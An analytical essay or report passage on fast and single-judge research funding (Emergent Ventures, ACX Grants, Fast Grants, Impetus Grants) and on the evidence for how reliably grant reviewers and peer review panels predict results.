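### Favouritism, blind spots and growth

Cowen concedes in his 2018 post that even an honest judge may fool himself and use grants to promote his own interests. He suggests that donors pick a judge whom they would be happy to see rise in status. He also expects a judge to want a reputation for finding talent, which discourages him from wasting grants on mediocre friends.

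This may satisfy a donor, who can stop giving, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the judge passed over for someone he knows. Cowen has called the grants "something you can win that's not about connections". Strangers can apply, and many winners have been obscure teenagers, but a person whom a past winner recommends surely has a better chance of getting his attention.

Publishing the winners' names allows some checking for favoritism. The 50th cohort, for example, includes someone at George Mason, Cowen's own university. One such winner proves nothing, but a critic could count them across all the cohorts, and nobody can do a similar count for the MacArthur Foundation's nominators. The check is still limited because the lists leave out the size of each grant and who recommended whom.

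A related worry is political bias, given Mercatus's free-market outlook and Thiel's money. Cowen told the Chronicle that he wasn't trying to produce right-leaning entrepreneurs. Even if he ignores applicants' politics, his readership will affect who applies.

Cowen also has little means of vetting people, whereas a university would at least have a personnel file on most academics. When asked about grantees who harass colleagues, he said he wanted winners whose behaviour reflected well on the programme but had no systematic data on how applicants behave elsewhere.

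One person's ignorance is a harder problem than favouritism, because good intentions don't fix it. The 50th cohort includes an independent physicist in Lviv developing a theory that a single wave explains matter, forces and gravity. A panel of physicists would very likely reject it, and panels are usually right about such theories. A single judge can fund it anyway, which is what Cowen wanted the model to allow. The reviewers Cowen consults can tell him what is wrong with an idea, but he has to recognise when to ask them and when to overrule them.

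Cowen will also keep overlooking the same kinds of applicants. Someone he finds dull will probably bore him again, whereas someone rejected by a committee may do better once its members change. He would like to solve this by having many funds with different judges, so that people he turned down could apply to someone else. He has suggested the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Jhumpa Lahiri and the journalist Ezra Klein, among others.

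Cowen is also relying on rival funds for growth. He said early on that the programme took too much of his own attention to expand tenfold. A bigger operation would need staff, which would bring back the problems he had set out to avoid. But his 2% target amounts to roughly $12 billion of the approximately $617 billion Americans gave in 2025, or more than 600,000 grants of $20,000. Cowen's main track now makes about 180 grants a year. Reaching the target would take well over 3,000 people making as many grants as he does, or much larger grants, which are riskier to leave to a single judge.

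The branches in India and Africa are a more practical way to grow, since each adds a judge who knows the region and can still decide without a committee. But Cowen has to choose those judges, and one bad appointment could affect hundreds of grants.

### What Emergent Ventures has published about its results

Emergent Ventures publishes its winners' names, usually with a line about each project. Most announcements don't say how much anyone received, and they don't report results. Grantees send Cowen short reports that could be the basis for a record of results, but he has not published them as a set. Volunteers have built searchable lists, including *Emergent Ventures Winners*, which help readers find people working on a subject but don't measure how well those people did.

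The best-known outside assessment is an essay by Tony Kulesa, a biomedical venture capitalist, who called Cowen the best curator of talent in the world. Economist Writing Every Day's *Tyler Cowen, Talent Curator* quotes his main evidence. Kulesa says that Cowen, with no insider knowledge of biotechnology, found people there whom leading universities, start-ups and investors had missed or noticed later. He contrasts this with prizes such as Forbes's 30 Under 30, which mostly go to people whom insiders already recognise. In Marginal Revolution's *Toward a theory of Emergent Ventures* (2021), Cowen replied that Kulesa overrated him but called the account "quite accurate and insightful".

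Spotting people before other experts do is a better test than counting famous alumni, because it deals with part of the selection problem. A winner nobody else had noticed probably had no other funder. But Kulesa's examples come from one field, and calculating a success rate would also require data on the winners who achieved little and the people Cowen rejected.

Cowen told the Chronicle in 2019 that he would consider the programme a success if it inspired people to do something similar, and that he hoped for "a dozen or 20" imitators. Imitators would show that the idea was attractive, but they wouldn't show that the grants worked.

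### Scott Alexander and his advisers

ACX Grants made about 40 grants in late 2021 and 33 in early 2024, for a total of about $3 million, or roughly $41,000 a grant. Recipients include companies, charities and university scientists as well as individuals. In 2025 Alexander received 654 applications and funded 42 (6.4%), according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). He told the rest that some had great ideas he couldn't evaluate deeply enough, couldn't afford, or couldn't fund because of conflicts of interest.

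At first he recruited experts informally. According to an account that readers quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he had no network for biology, so he formed a committee from an ex-girlfriend in biotech, two of her friends, a commenter on his blog and a woman he had met at a party. One of the friends turned out to be a semi-professional grantmaker. The woman from the party sent detailed notes, pointing out, for example, that an obscure laboratory in Kazakhstan had already studied a problem.

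One reader objected that relying on others would lead Alexander to fund what existing organisations already fund, when his own perspective was the one thing they couldn't copy. Cowen makes a similar argument. Advisers without a veto avoid this problem in principle because the judge can ignore them, but a psychiatrist who doesn't understand a proposal about immune cells will nearly always follow the immunologist's advice, which effectively gives the immunologist a veto.

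Expert advice may also be unavailable. One grantee reported progress in getting human cells to begin the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm. Alexander wrote that the only evaluator he trusted to understand the report had recently started a competing company, so he would "just have to hope that all of this is good".

### How Alexander judged 73 grants

After a year, Alexander asked the first grantees to rate their own progress out of 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* lists the scores, which are hard to compare because someone who promised little can easily beat expectations. Pedro Silva, who was looking for the molecular targets of seven natural antibiotics, gave himself an 8 but sent no update in the next round.

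Alexander followed this in 2025 with Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which covers 73 grants. He marks 17 as having sent no update that year, although he could often learn something from a website. Two grantees had returned the money, one of them because the research was harder than the grantee had expected.

Alexander never says how many of the 73 succeeded. He singles out 14 projects: five accomplishments, four intermediate results and five he is still especially optimistic about. He thinks this understates the total, because other projects may produce results later or in ways that are hard to measure.

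His five accomplishments rest on quite different evidence:

| Accomplishment | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| Better conditions for 30 million farmed fish in Turkey | Commitments from producers, as the grantee reported them |
| Manifold, a prediction market | A working site with thousands of users, which began with $20,000 from Alexander |
| Thousands of jobs in Rwanda and elsewhere | The grantee says its work contributed to 2,000 formal jobs in Rwanda |
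| Dozens to hundreds of lives saved in Nigeria | An evaluation found that birth attendants gave better care after a course |
| A new voting method in Seattle | Voters passed a rival to the grantee's proposal |

For the last one, Alexander had funded a campaign for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a competing method, instant-runoff voting, on the same ballot, and it narrowly won. Alexander asks in his entry whether this counts as a success, but still lists it.

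He also estimated the grants' financial return. He valued the start-ups that came out of them at about $50 million and assumed that an early investor would own 5%, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they were worth $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million on $3 million spent. Alexander treats this only as a sanity check and warns that much of the start-up value came from one outlier. A more basic problem is that the value of an investor's 5% stake doesn't show how much of the start-ups' success the grants caused. Sourcery's estimate of billions for the Thiel Fellowship has the same flaw, though Alexander's 5% is much more modest than counting the companies' full value.

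He found the science grants the hardest to judge. One grant funded a survey of attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, which led to a published paper, as planned. He thought the paper was great and assumed that it would make such trials more likely, but he found its effect hard to measure. He wrote of the science grants in general that "it's hard to judge whether anything useful has changed".

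Lobbying groups impressed him more. Good Ancestors, an Australian group that an early grant helped start, gave evidence on AI safety to the country's Senate, and he thought its achievements alone justified much of the cost of all the grants. But he wondered whether lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful. Other funders had told him that a lobbying group that looked excellent might do harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

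How a grant is judged can also depend on whether it was for a project or a person. One team set out to write software to check the designs of drug trials. It made its method about ten million times more efficient, showed it to regulators, and then left for AI safety research when GPT-4 appeared. A funder of drug-trial software would count the grant as a failure. Alexander nearly always approves of such moves, though he still wonders what the original project might have become.

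He was disappointed that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. His example is Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, and which already had money from a large foundation. It promotes a technology that identifies male chicks in the egg, so that farms needn't kill them after hatching. According to the group, outside evaluators estimated that it had brought American adoption forward by more than seven years. This result matters for Cowen's argument because if obvious candidates do best, there is less need for a judge who is unusually good at spotting talent. But Manifold, one of the scrappy start-ups, was among his greatest successes.

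A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten argued that the comparison is misleading because Alexander may be worse at telling good applicants from bad when they have no credentials. If so, his uncredentialled grantees would do worse on average even if just as many good people had applied. The same problem could affect his finding that applicants who wrote well were good bets, which he admits is self-serving for a writer. Only a different kind of judge could discover whether talented people who write badly were applying.

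Another reader suggested asking rejected applicants how their projects had gone without the money. The 2025 round alone left 612 people to ask.

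## Fast Grants: a small panel deciding within days

Tyler Cowen had been choosing Emergent Ventures winners for about eighteen months when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In March 2020, he and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, decided in a five-minute phone call to fund research on the virus. Stiffman (2023) recounts in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* that scientists who wanted to switch to COVID-19 were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants. Fast Grants used the administrative systems of Emergent Ventures but replaced its single judge with a panel of 20 biomedical researchers, who could assess applications that Cowen, an economist, would have struggled to judge.

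### From a 30-minute form to a bank transfer

Collison and Cowen founded the scheme with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. They describe how it worked in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. Applicants filled in a form designed to take less than 30 minutes. They had to be principal investigators, scientists who run their own laboratories or research programmes, and already be working on COVID-19. Because the rules were so strict, the founders expected a few hundred applications at most. They received 4,000 serious ones within a week and more than 6,000 in the end.

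The reviewers came from top universities and laboratories, and most were early in their careers. At least three of them read every winning application. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding, even if a third was unimpressed. In effect, each winner needed a champion, as startups do at many venture capital firms.

To see what the rule does, suppose that a divisive proposal has a 30% chance of exciting any one reviewer, and a weak proposal has a 5% chance. If three reviewers judge independently, the chances of approval are:

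| Rule | Divisive proposal | Weak proposal |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer is excited | 66% | 14% |
| At least two are | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three are | 3% | 0.01% |

Requiring only one champion lets through most of the divisive proposals, but also many weak ones when the pool is large. If 5,000 of the 6,000 applications had been weak and three people had read each, about 700 of the weak ones would have found a champion, far more than Fast Grants could fund. So the rule works only if reviewers champion few proposals or most applications are good. The founders say the quality surprised them and there was virtually no spam.

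The first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers needed a closer look at earlier results. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that one early applicant, Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician who studied COVID-19 in children, waited longer than 48 hours. He applied on 6 April 2020, heard that he had won on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. That was still much faster than the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically takes between 200 and 600 days just to decide.

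Recipients had to post their results as free preprints and send a one-paragraph progress update each month. They could change their plans as long as the money still went to COVID-19 research.

Fast Grants raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000, averaging about $190,000. Roughly 4% of applications succeeded. Four part-time staff ran it, each working a few hours a week once it was set up, and the Mercatus Center took less than 3% for overheads. The founders were surprised that several people gave seven-figure sums without speaking to them, while few organisations gave anything. They think organisations held back because the scheme looked too odd to defend.

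### Four to eight minutes per application

The founders estimate that each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours for the whole panel. Spread evenly over 6,000 applications, that is four to eight minutes each. Most applications must have received less, because the winners had several readers. If three people each spent 20 minutes on every winner, those readings took 260 hours and left 1.5 to 5.6 minutes for each of the other applications.

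A virologist with five minutes can recognise a leading coronavirus laboratory, judge whether a method suits the question and reject a plan that would take three years. She doesn't have time to check whether a trial has enough patients to detect an effect, read the earlier papers that the plan relies on or find out whether a hospital has agreed to take part, and she would probably miss a plausible lie.

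The eligibility rule made such a quick reading much safer. All applicants had passed a university's checks, and because they were already working on COVID-19, reviewers didn't have to guess whether they could get started. Unaffiliated applicants lack those checks, so the scheme's record is weak evidence of how well a fast panel would choose among them.

The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They admit that the process aimed to spot promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness", and they don't recommend a 48-hour deadline for everything. They could have tested their claim about reviewing time cheaply by giving a second panel a few hundred applications and a week to read them. If the two panels had mostly picked the same winners, the extra time would have made little difference.

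### Why so many winners were at top universities

A large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, with Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco among the main recipients. The founders had assumed that scientists at the most prestigious universities would soon have plenty of money and Fast Grants would be most useful elsewhere. Unlike NIH reviewers, Fast Grants reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution.

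Part of the explanation is that many of these scientists had little or no other funding for the work when they applied. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the NIH had not yet funded any of the many COVID-19 proposals Berkeley researchers had submitted.

The entry rules probably mattered too. In April 2020, people who ran a laboratory already working on the new coronavirus were disproportionately at big research universities, which have the equipment for handling dangerous viruses and could keep some buildings open during a lockdown. An open call restricted to these people will produce a list full of famous names even if the reviewers are unbiased.

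But the reviewers may have favored people they had heard of. They had only a few minutes for each form, and a person's reputation is the quickest thing to assess. Reviewers from top universities will have heard of more people at top universities. Edward Mills, a health researcher at McMaster University in Ontario who won the largest grant, told Borthwick approvingly that Fast Grants "found people who had a history being highly productive". When the Carnegie Institution's advisers looked for exceptional people in 1902, they also found them close to home.

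Success rates for each university would help separate these explanations. If Berkeley's applicants won no more often than applicants from less famous places, the concentration came from who applied. The founders have the figures but did not include them in their account.

Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic, but argue against making its methods the standard for science. They expect this would seriously harm equity and transparency, and doubt it would deliver the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. The concentration of grants at top universities supports their worry about equity, though slower funders also favour those universities. In an emergency, getting a test or a drug quickly matters more than who gets the money. Speed is a weaker justification for unequal funding in a permanent scheme,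 where the same people could keep winning for decades.

### What recipients said about the money

About a year after the launch, the founders asked recipients how much the grant had sped up their work. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had happened a few months sooner. The founders don't report how many of the 260 recipients replied.

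They question the larger figure themselves in their a16z article, writing that most of these scientists might well have found the money somewhere eventually. Their best guess is that Fast Grants brought forward some quite important work by perhaps six months, which they would count as a great success. They add that the scheme did not make vaccines arrive any sooner, and that the arrival of vaccines mattered more than anything else in ending the emergency.

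Recipients had reasons to answer generously, since they were grateful, the people asking were rich, and some may have hoped for another grant. But "it would not have happened" and "we'd have found money in six months" can both be true of the same project. If a laboratory had wanted to study the swab shortage of spring 2020 but had not got its money until the following winter, the study would no longer have been worth doing.

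Two Canadian grants show how hard it is to tell whether research would have been delayed or never done without Fast Grants. John Bell, in Ottawa, usually engineers viruses to attack cancers. His cancer grants did not allow him to turn those viruses into a COVID-19 vaccine, and he told Borthwick that the research would have been impossible without Fast Grants. A single dose later produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys. Canada's national health research agency then gave him a major grant based on data that Fast Grants had paid for, so it probably wouldn't have funded him at the start. The same agency later funded Maguire's study of children. In his case, it is easier to imagine that the agency would eventually have paid for the whole study.

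Without the grant, almost all of these scientists would still have had a salary and a laboratory, and they would have worked on something else or waited. Someone who needs a grant to pay the rent might have had to leave research, and the survey has no information about people in that position.

In the same survey, 78% of scientists said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. These answers are about intentions, and they come from people who had just benefited from an unusual funder. Even so, they suggest that the usual system keeps many scientists from using the judgement they were chosen for.

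### A saliva test and an antidepressant

The founders' favourite example is SalivaDirect, a Yale test that detects the virus in saliva. Standard tests in early 2020 needed a long swab and a trained person to take a sample from the back of the nose, and both were scarce. The Yale team showed that saliva worked just as well. Yale's School of Public Health could not fund the work in time, although the university's endowment was over $30 billion. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the test emergency approval in August 2020, about four months after Fast Grants opened.

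The National Basketball Association and its players' union also paid for some of the SalivaDirect research because they needed a convenient way to test players. The test might therefore have been developed without Fast Grants, although perhaps not by August. Yale let other laboratories use the method without buying special kits, which made it useful while laboratory tests were scarce. Rapid home tests later took over most everyday testing, so SalivaDirect would have lost much of its value if it had been delayed by six months.

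The second example has held up less well. In 2021 the founders wrote that a common generic drug, which they did not name, had cut hospital admissions by about 40% in the interim results of a trial they had funded. The drug was almost certainly fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023) lists the fluvoxamine trial among the projects Fast Grants supported. The trial was part of Mills's TOGETHER project, which tested several treatments at once against a placebo.

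The final results that October showed a reduction of up to 30%. Doctors in many countries began to prescribe fluvoxamine, and several places, including Ontario, added it to their treatment guidelines. But in May 2022 the FDA declined to authorise the drug for COVID-19. It was not persuaded by the trial's main measure, which counted patients who had spent more than six hours in an emergency unit along with those sent to hospital.

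Later American trials were disappointing. COVID-OUT, reported in 2022, used half the dose and found no significant benefit. ACTIV-6 tested the lower dose and then the full one, and patients recovered no faster on either. Many people in these trials had been vaccinated and very few were hospitalized, so the trials can't rule out that fluvoxamine helped the mostly unvaccinated patients of early 2021. Still, fluvoxamine never became a standard treatment.

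The drop from 40% to 30% probably reflects regression to the mean, because the founders had singled out an exciting interim result. Even after the more reliable final results were out, the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* still cited the 40% figure as an achievement of Fast Grants.

None of this makes the grant to Mills a mistake, because a good trial is worth paying for whether or not the drug works. TOGETHER also found that ivermectin, which many people were taking for COVID-19, did not help. Mills said that no traditional source would have funded the project, and he credited the quick payment with letting his team start recruiting patients in Brazil early.

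Fast Grants was much less successful with drug trials in the United States. It funded a number of them, but very few took place because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. Even when a funder decides in two days, a project can wait months for other approvals. Unaffiliated researchers usually need approval from fewer such offices, but they can't run a clinical trial without any.

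The founders counted 356 papers that credited Fast Grants by mid-2021. They say the grants helped increase US sequencing to track new variants about sixfold around the start of that year. They also concede that many grants do not seem to have led to anything useful, which they would expect of any funder who takes risks.

### Peterson, Nosek and the missing evidence

David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organisations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that massive grants to individuals can be "deeply problematic". He thinks protecting scientists from bureaucracy can be useful within limits, but he doesn't want donors' experiments to reshape science as a whole. Some scientists had complained to him that technology billionaires treat science like the taxi business, as an old industry to disrupt. Others said the donors did not understand how much scientific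 fields differ.

His first objection hardly applies to Fast Grants, which never gave more than $500,000 and paid for work at universities. His last one is more relevant. Quick decisions suited a problem that thousands of qualified people had already dropped their other work to address. In a field where researchers disagree about what the problem is, a panel can settle much less in five minutes with a form.

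Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for more transparent research, welcomes the new funders because science has not had "a culture of experimentation" in how it hands out money. He complains, though, that people keep launching such schemes with good ideas and good intentions "but without good evidence" of whether they work. His criticism is friendly, since he sits on the board of the Good Science Project, an advocacy group whose biggest donors are Collison and his brother John.

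Fast Grants illustrates his point. It rejected more than 5,700 applicants, and its software had recorded reviewers' scores, so it could have tracked its runners-up, as the MacArthur and Thiel foundations could. That would have tested the 64% figure far better than asking the winners.

Critics also question how new the idea was. The founders were right that the NIH was slow, but another federal funder, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has made small, quick grants since 1990. Its RAPID programme alone grew from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, according to Asparouhova. The 2020 total was more than twice what Fast Grants gave out in its whole existence.

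The NSF's older scheme has also had a proper evaluation. In *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, Lang (2024) cites a 2013 study by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, which found that about one in ten of these small grants led to transformative results. That is an impressive rate for such small grants, if one accepts the study's definition of transformative. Lang runs a foundation that makes small grants, so he has a stake in whether they work. He points out that NSF staff never embraced the idea. In 2009 the agency's director urged them to spend up to 5% of their budgets on quick and exploratory grants, but the share was still below 3% in 2020.

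### Impetus Grants and other successors

Several schemes imitated Fast Grants, including ones for climate research and female reproductive biology, and some funders of AI safety research also borrowed from it. Impetus Grants, which funds research on ageing, has the most published figures of these imitators. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist who had returned an NIH award to start a company, co-founded it in 2021. In the Federation of American Scientists' *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, he says he got the idea from hearing Collison describe Fast Grants, whose results sounded to him much like the NIH's without the year of waiting.

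Impetus funds research on ageing, which is not an emergency, so it is a better guide to how the method works in ordinary times. Applications to the first round were under a page long, and most decisions took less than three weeks. Grants go up to $500,000. One strongly supportive reviewer is usually enough for a proposal to be funded, according to Impetus Grants' *About Impetus*. Applicants don't need an academic post, but anyone proposing research must have somewhere to do it.

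Unlike Fast Grants, Impetus had reviewers judge an idea's likely impact without knowing whose it was. This made it a fast way to choose projects, which is nearly the opposite of betting on a person. Borch Jensen thinks the anonymous review changed who won, since almost a quarter of the first awards went to graduate students and postdocs (junior researchers who have a doctorate but don't yet run a laboratory).

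The figures in Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1* and Impetus Grants' *Round 3* show how success rates changed as the scheme became better known:

| | Round 1 (2021) | Round 3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 98 | 34 |
| All applicants | 15% | 3.2% |
| Graduate students | 26% | 2.3% |
| Postdocs | 16% | 3.3% |
| Outside academia | 9.6% | 2.9% |

Students did much better than average in the first round but slightly worse than average in the third, when professors had the highest success rate, at 3.4%. The third round had 1,050 applications and only 34 winners, so one or two different decisions could have reversed that order. Still, the early advantage for junior people was gone by then. People outside academia did worse than average in the first round, even though reviewers could not see their credentials when judging the idea. Perhaps their proposals were weaker, or they had nowhere to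 do the experiments.

Impetus was also more candid than most funders about how many of its projects could have found money elsewhere. It estimated that about 27% of the first 98 would not have been funded by traditional sources, which implies that nearly three-quarters would have. The 64% figure for Fast Grants is probably higher largely because its recipients were describing their own projects, while Impetus was guessing about other people's.

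By its own count, Impetus Grants has given out $34 million and spent about 1% of donations on overheads. It promised four clinical trials and ten candidate treatments in its first announcement, but those were plans. Some grantees had preprints out within a year of applying. Corina Amor, a first-round winner, published a paper in *Nature Aging* in January 2024 on engineered immune cells that clear out worn-out cells in mice. Sandoval, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, lists 13 sources of funding for the paper, including the NIH, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Norn Group, the charity behind Impetus, so the fast grant's contribution can't be separated from that of the other funders.

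Borch Jensen expects Impetus to produce more breakthroughs and more failures than a traditional funder would with the same money, though he also says, "We don't have a counterfactual." To encourage people to report failures, Impetus arranged for the journal *GeroScience* to publish a special issue that would accept negative results. If enough grantees use it, outsiders will be able to see how often the bold ideas were wrong, which most of the older schemes don't allow.

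Mills doubts that large agencies could copy Fast Grants, because he thinks it depended on leaders who wanted to disrupt the system. In 2021 Collison and Hsu went on to help launch the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, for which Collison and other donors pledged more than $650 million. Its funding is as flexible as that of Fast Grants but much slower. Biomedical scientists receive renewable eight-year funding that isn't tied to a project, and they can keep their university posts.

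## Whether quick decisions choose worse people

The founders of Fast Grants doubted that longer reviews would have changed many of their choices, although reviewers spent only a few minutes on most applications. A slower review is usually somewhat more accurate, but it takes more of reviewers' and applicants' time. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have a formula for what the extra accuracy is worth.

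### What better judgement is worth

Validity is the correlation between a selector's scores and how well applicants later do. It runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. Selection intensity is the average score of the people chosen, measured in standard deviations above the average of the whole pool. Multiplying the two gives the average quality of the people chosen, again in standard deviations above the pool:

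*average quality of those chosen = validity × selection intensity*

If scores follow a bell curve, selection intensity (how far the average chosen applicant scores above the average applicant, in standard deviations) is about 1.40 when a funder chooses the top 20% of applicants and 2.06 when it chooses the top 5%. Employers can look up the results in O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*. A textbook chapter, *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, multiplies them by the value of one standard deviation of job performance to express them in money.

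Suppose a fund has 400 applicants for 20 grants. A quick reading has a validity of 0.3, and a longer review raises it to 0.4.

| | Choosing 20% | Choosing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reading (validity 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Longer review (validity 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.82 |

If the fund chooses 5% of applicants, the longer review raises its grantees' average by about 0.2 standard deviations. The fund would gain more by keeping the quick reading and finding a pool of applicants who were 0.3 standard deviations better on average, which would bring its grantees' average to 0.92. Slow review would choose worse people than quick review if strong candidates took other jobs while they waited and the pool's average fell by more than 0.2.

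If returns are heavy-tailed, so that a few people produce most of the value, the average understates the benefit of the longer review. Four of the 400 applicants are in the top 1%. Under the same assumptions, the quick reading would fund 0.8 of those four on average and the longer review about one. That is a large proportional gain, but both methods miss most of the four.

Reviewing also costs money. *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Herbert, Graves and colleagues, 2015) estimates that reviewing cost A$1,649 per proposal at Australia's main medical research funder, where panels of 12 people met for a week. At that price, a funder that chose 5% of applicants would spend about A$33,000 per award. This might be reasonable for a large medical grant, but it is more than a typical Emergent Ventures grant.

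### What more reviewers add

The obvious way to raise validity is to ask more people. A reviewer's score reflects personal taste and luck as well as merit, and averaging cancels out some of the taste and luck. Researchers measure the result as reliability, which is roughly the correlation to expect between the scores from one set of reviewers and those from another set of the same size. If one reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for the average of *k* reviewers. Validity then rises with the square root of reliability. Here is what happens if a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.2 and a validity of 0.2:

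| Reviewers | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Two extra reviewers raise validity by 0.09. The next 13 together add only slightly more than that, roughly the gain from the longer review in the example. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If all 16 overrate people from Stanford, averaging their ratings won't remove that bias.

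Averaging scores can also reject an applicant who divides reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give one applicant 10, 10 and 3 out of 10, and all give another applicant 8. The second wins by an average of 8 to 7.7, although two of the three reviewers gave the first a perfect score. The first would have had the better chance under Fast Grants' champion rule.

It is hard to find out how often averaging reviewers' scores leads funders to reject someone exceptional, because they can usually follow only the winners. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines the 227 grants, out of 2,063 applications, that won on their average scores, so its sample leaves out the applicants whom averaging hurt most.

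### How far careful reviewers agree

Grant reviewers agree little with one another. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement about which applications were better, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed.

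Discussion helped reviewers on the same panel agree, but it didn't make different panels agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement in four mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

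In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 proposals* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists score 48 applications, with about 26 readers for each. The researchers estimated that scores from three reviewers, the usual number, have a combined reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

These experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had eventually funded every proposal in the mock panels, some after revision. The same was true of Forscher's 48 proposals, so reviewers had no hopeless proposals that they could easily agree to reject.

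*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 real reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

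The Norwegian reviews are also the best evidence here on what extra effort achieves. Reviewers assigned to study an application in depth disagreed only about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Those chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. They may still have been right more often, since a panel can agree on a mistake.

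Some funders do much better. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union scheme that funds researchers. Reviewers nearly everywhere also agree more easily on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. A funder can therefore probably remove the weak applications quickly without losing much.

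### Whether scores predict results

The most favourable evidence for slow review comes from an analysis of more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records, projects that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten points on a 100-point scale) led to 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. So reviewers were noticing something that past publications didn't show.

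Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of those grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds grants that score lower. Within that group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

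Both results can be right, because better-scoring grants can do better on average over tens of thousands of cases even if the scores are nearly useless for choosing between two good applications. Fang and his co-authors also point out that the full data include grants with scores too poor to win funding today, which makes reviewers' task look easier than it is.

Looking only at winners has the opposite effect, since it leaves out whatever reviewers got right by rejecting people. If scores had a validity of 0.2 across all applicants, the correlation within the top fifth would shrink to about 0.1. That would explain 1% of the variation, which is close to what Fang and his co-authors found. This estimate is rough, and citations are a crude measure of quality, but it suggests that months of expert review can have a validity well below the 0.4 in the example above.

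### Quick panels against slow ones

None of this evidence directly compares quick reviews with slow ones. Two experiments did, but they compared only the funding decisions, not what applicants went on to achieve.

Herbert and colleagues tested two shorter review processes on 72 proposals that were also going through the official Australian process, in which panels read about 100 pages per proposal. In one, seven-person panels read a shorter version with a nine-page research plan and brief track records. In the other, two reviewers read just the plan and a summary, without meeting. The seven-person panels made the same decision as the official ones on 72% of proposals, and the pairs of reviewers on 74%.

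Those percentages overstate the agreement, because most proposals lose under any system. The official panels funded 15 of the 72. The seven-person panels chose six of those 15, and the pairs chose one. If the pairs had picked their six winners at random, they would have agreed with the official panels about 74% of the time, the same as they actually did. The seven-person panels did somewhat better than the 65% expected by chance.

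This doesn't show that the quick reviewers were wrong, because the official process might not have produced the same list if it were repeated. In three earlier experiments, pairs of panels using the same or similar full procedures agreed on only 65–76% of decisions.

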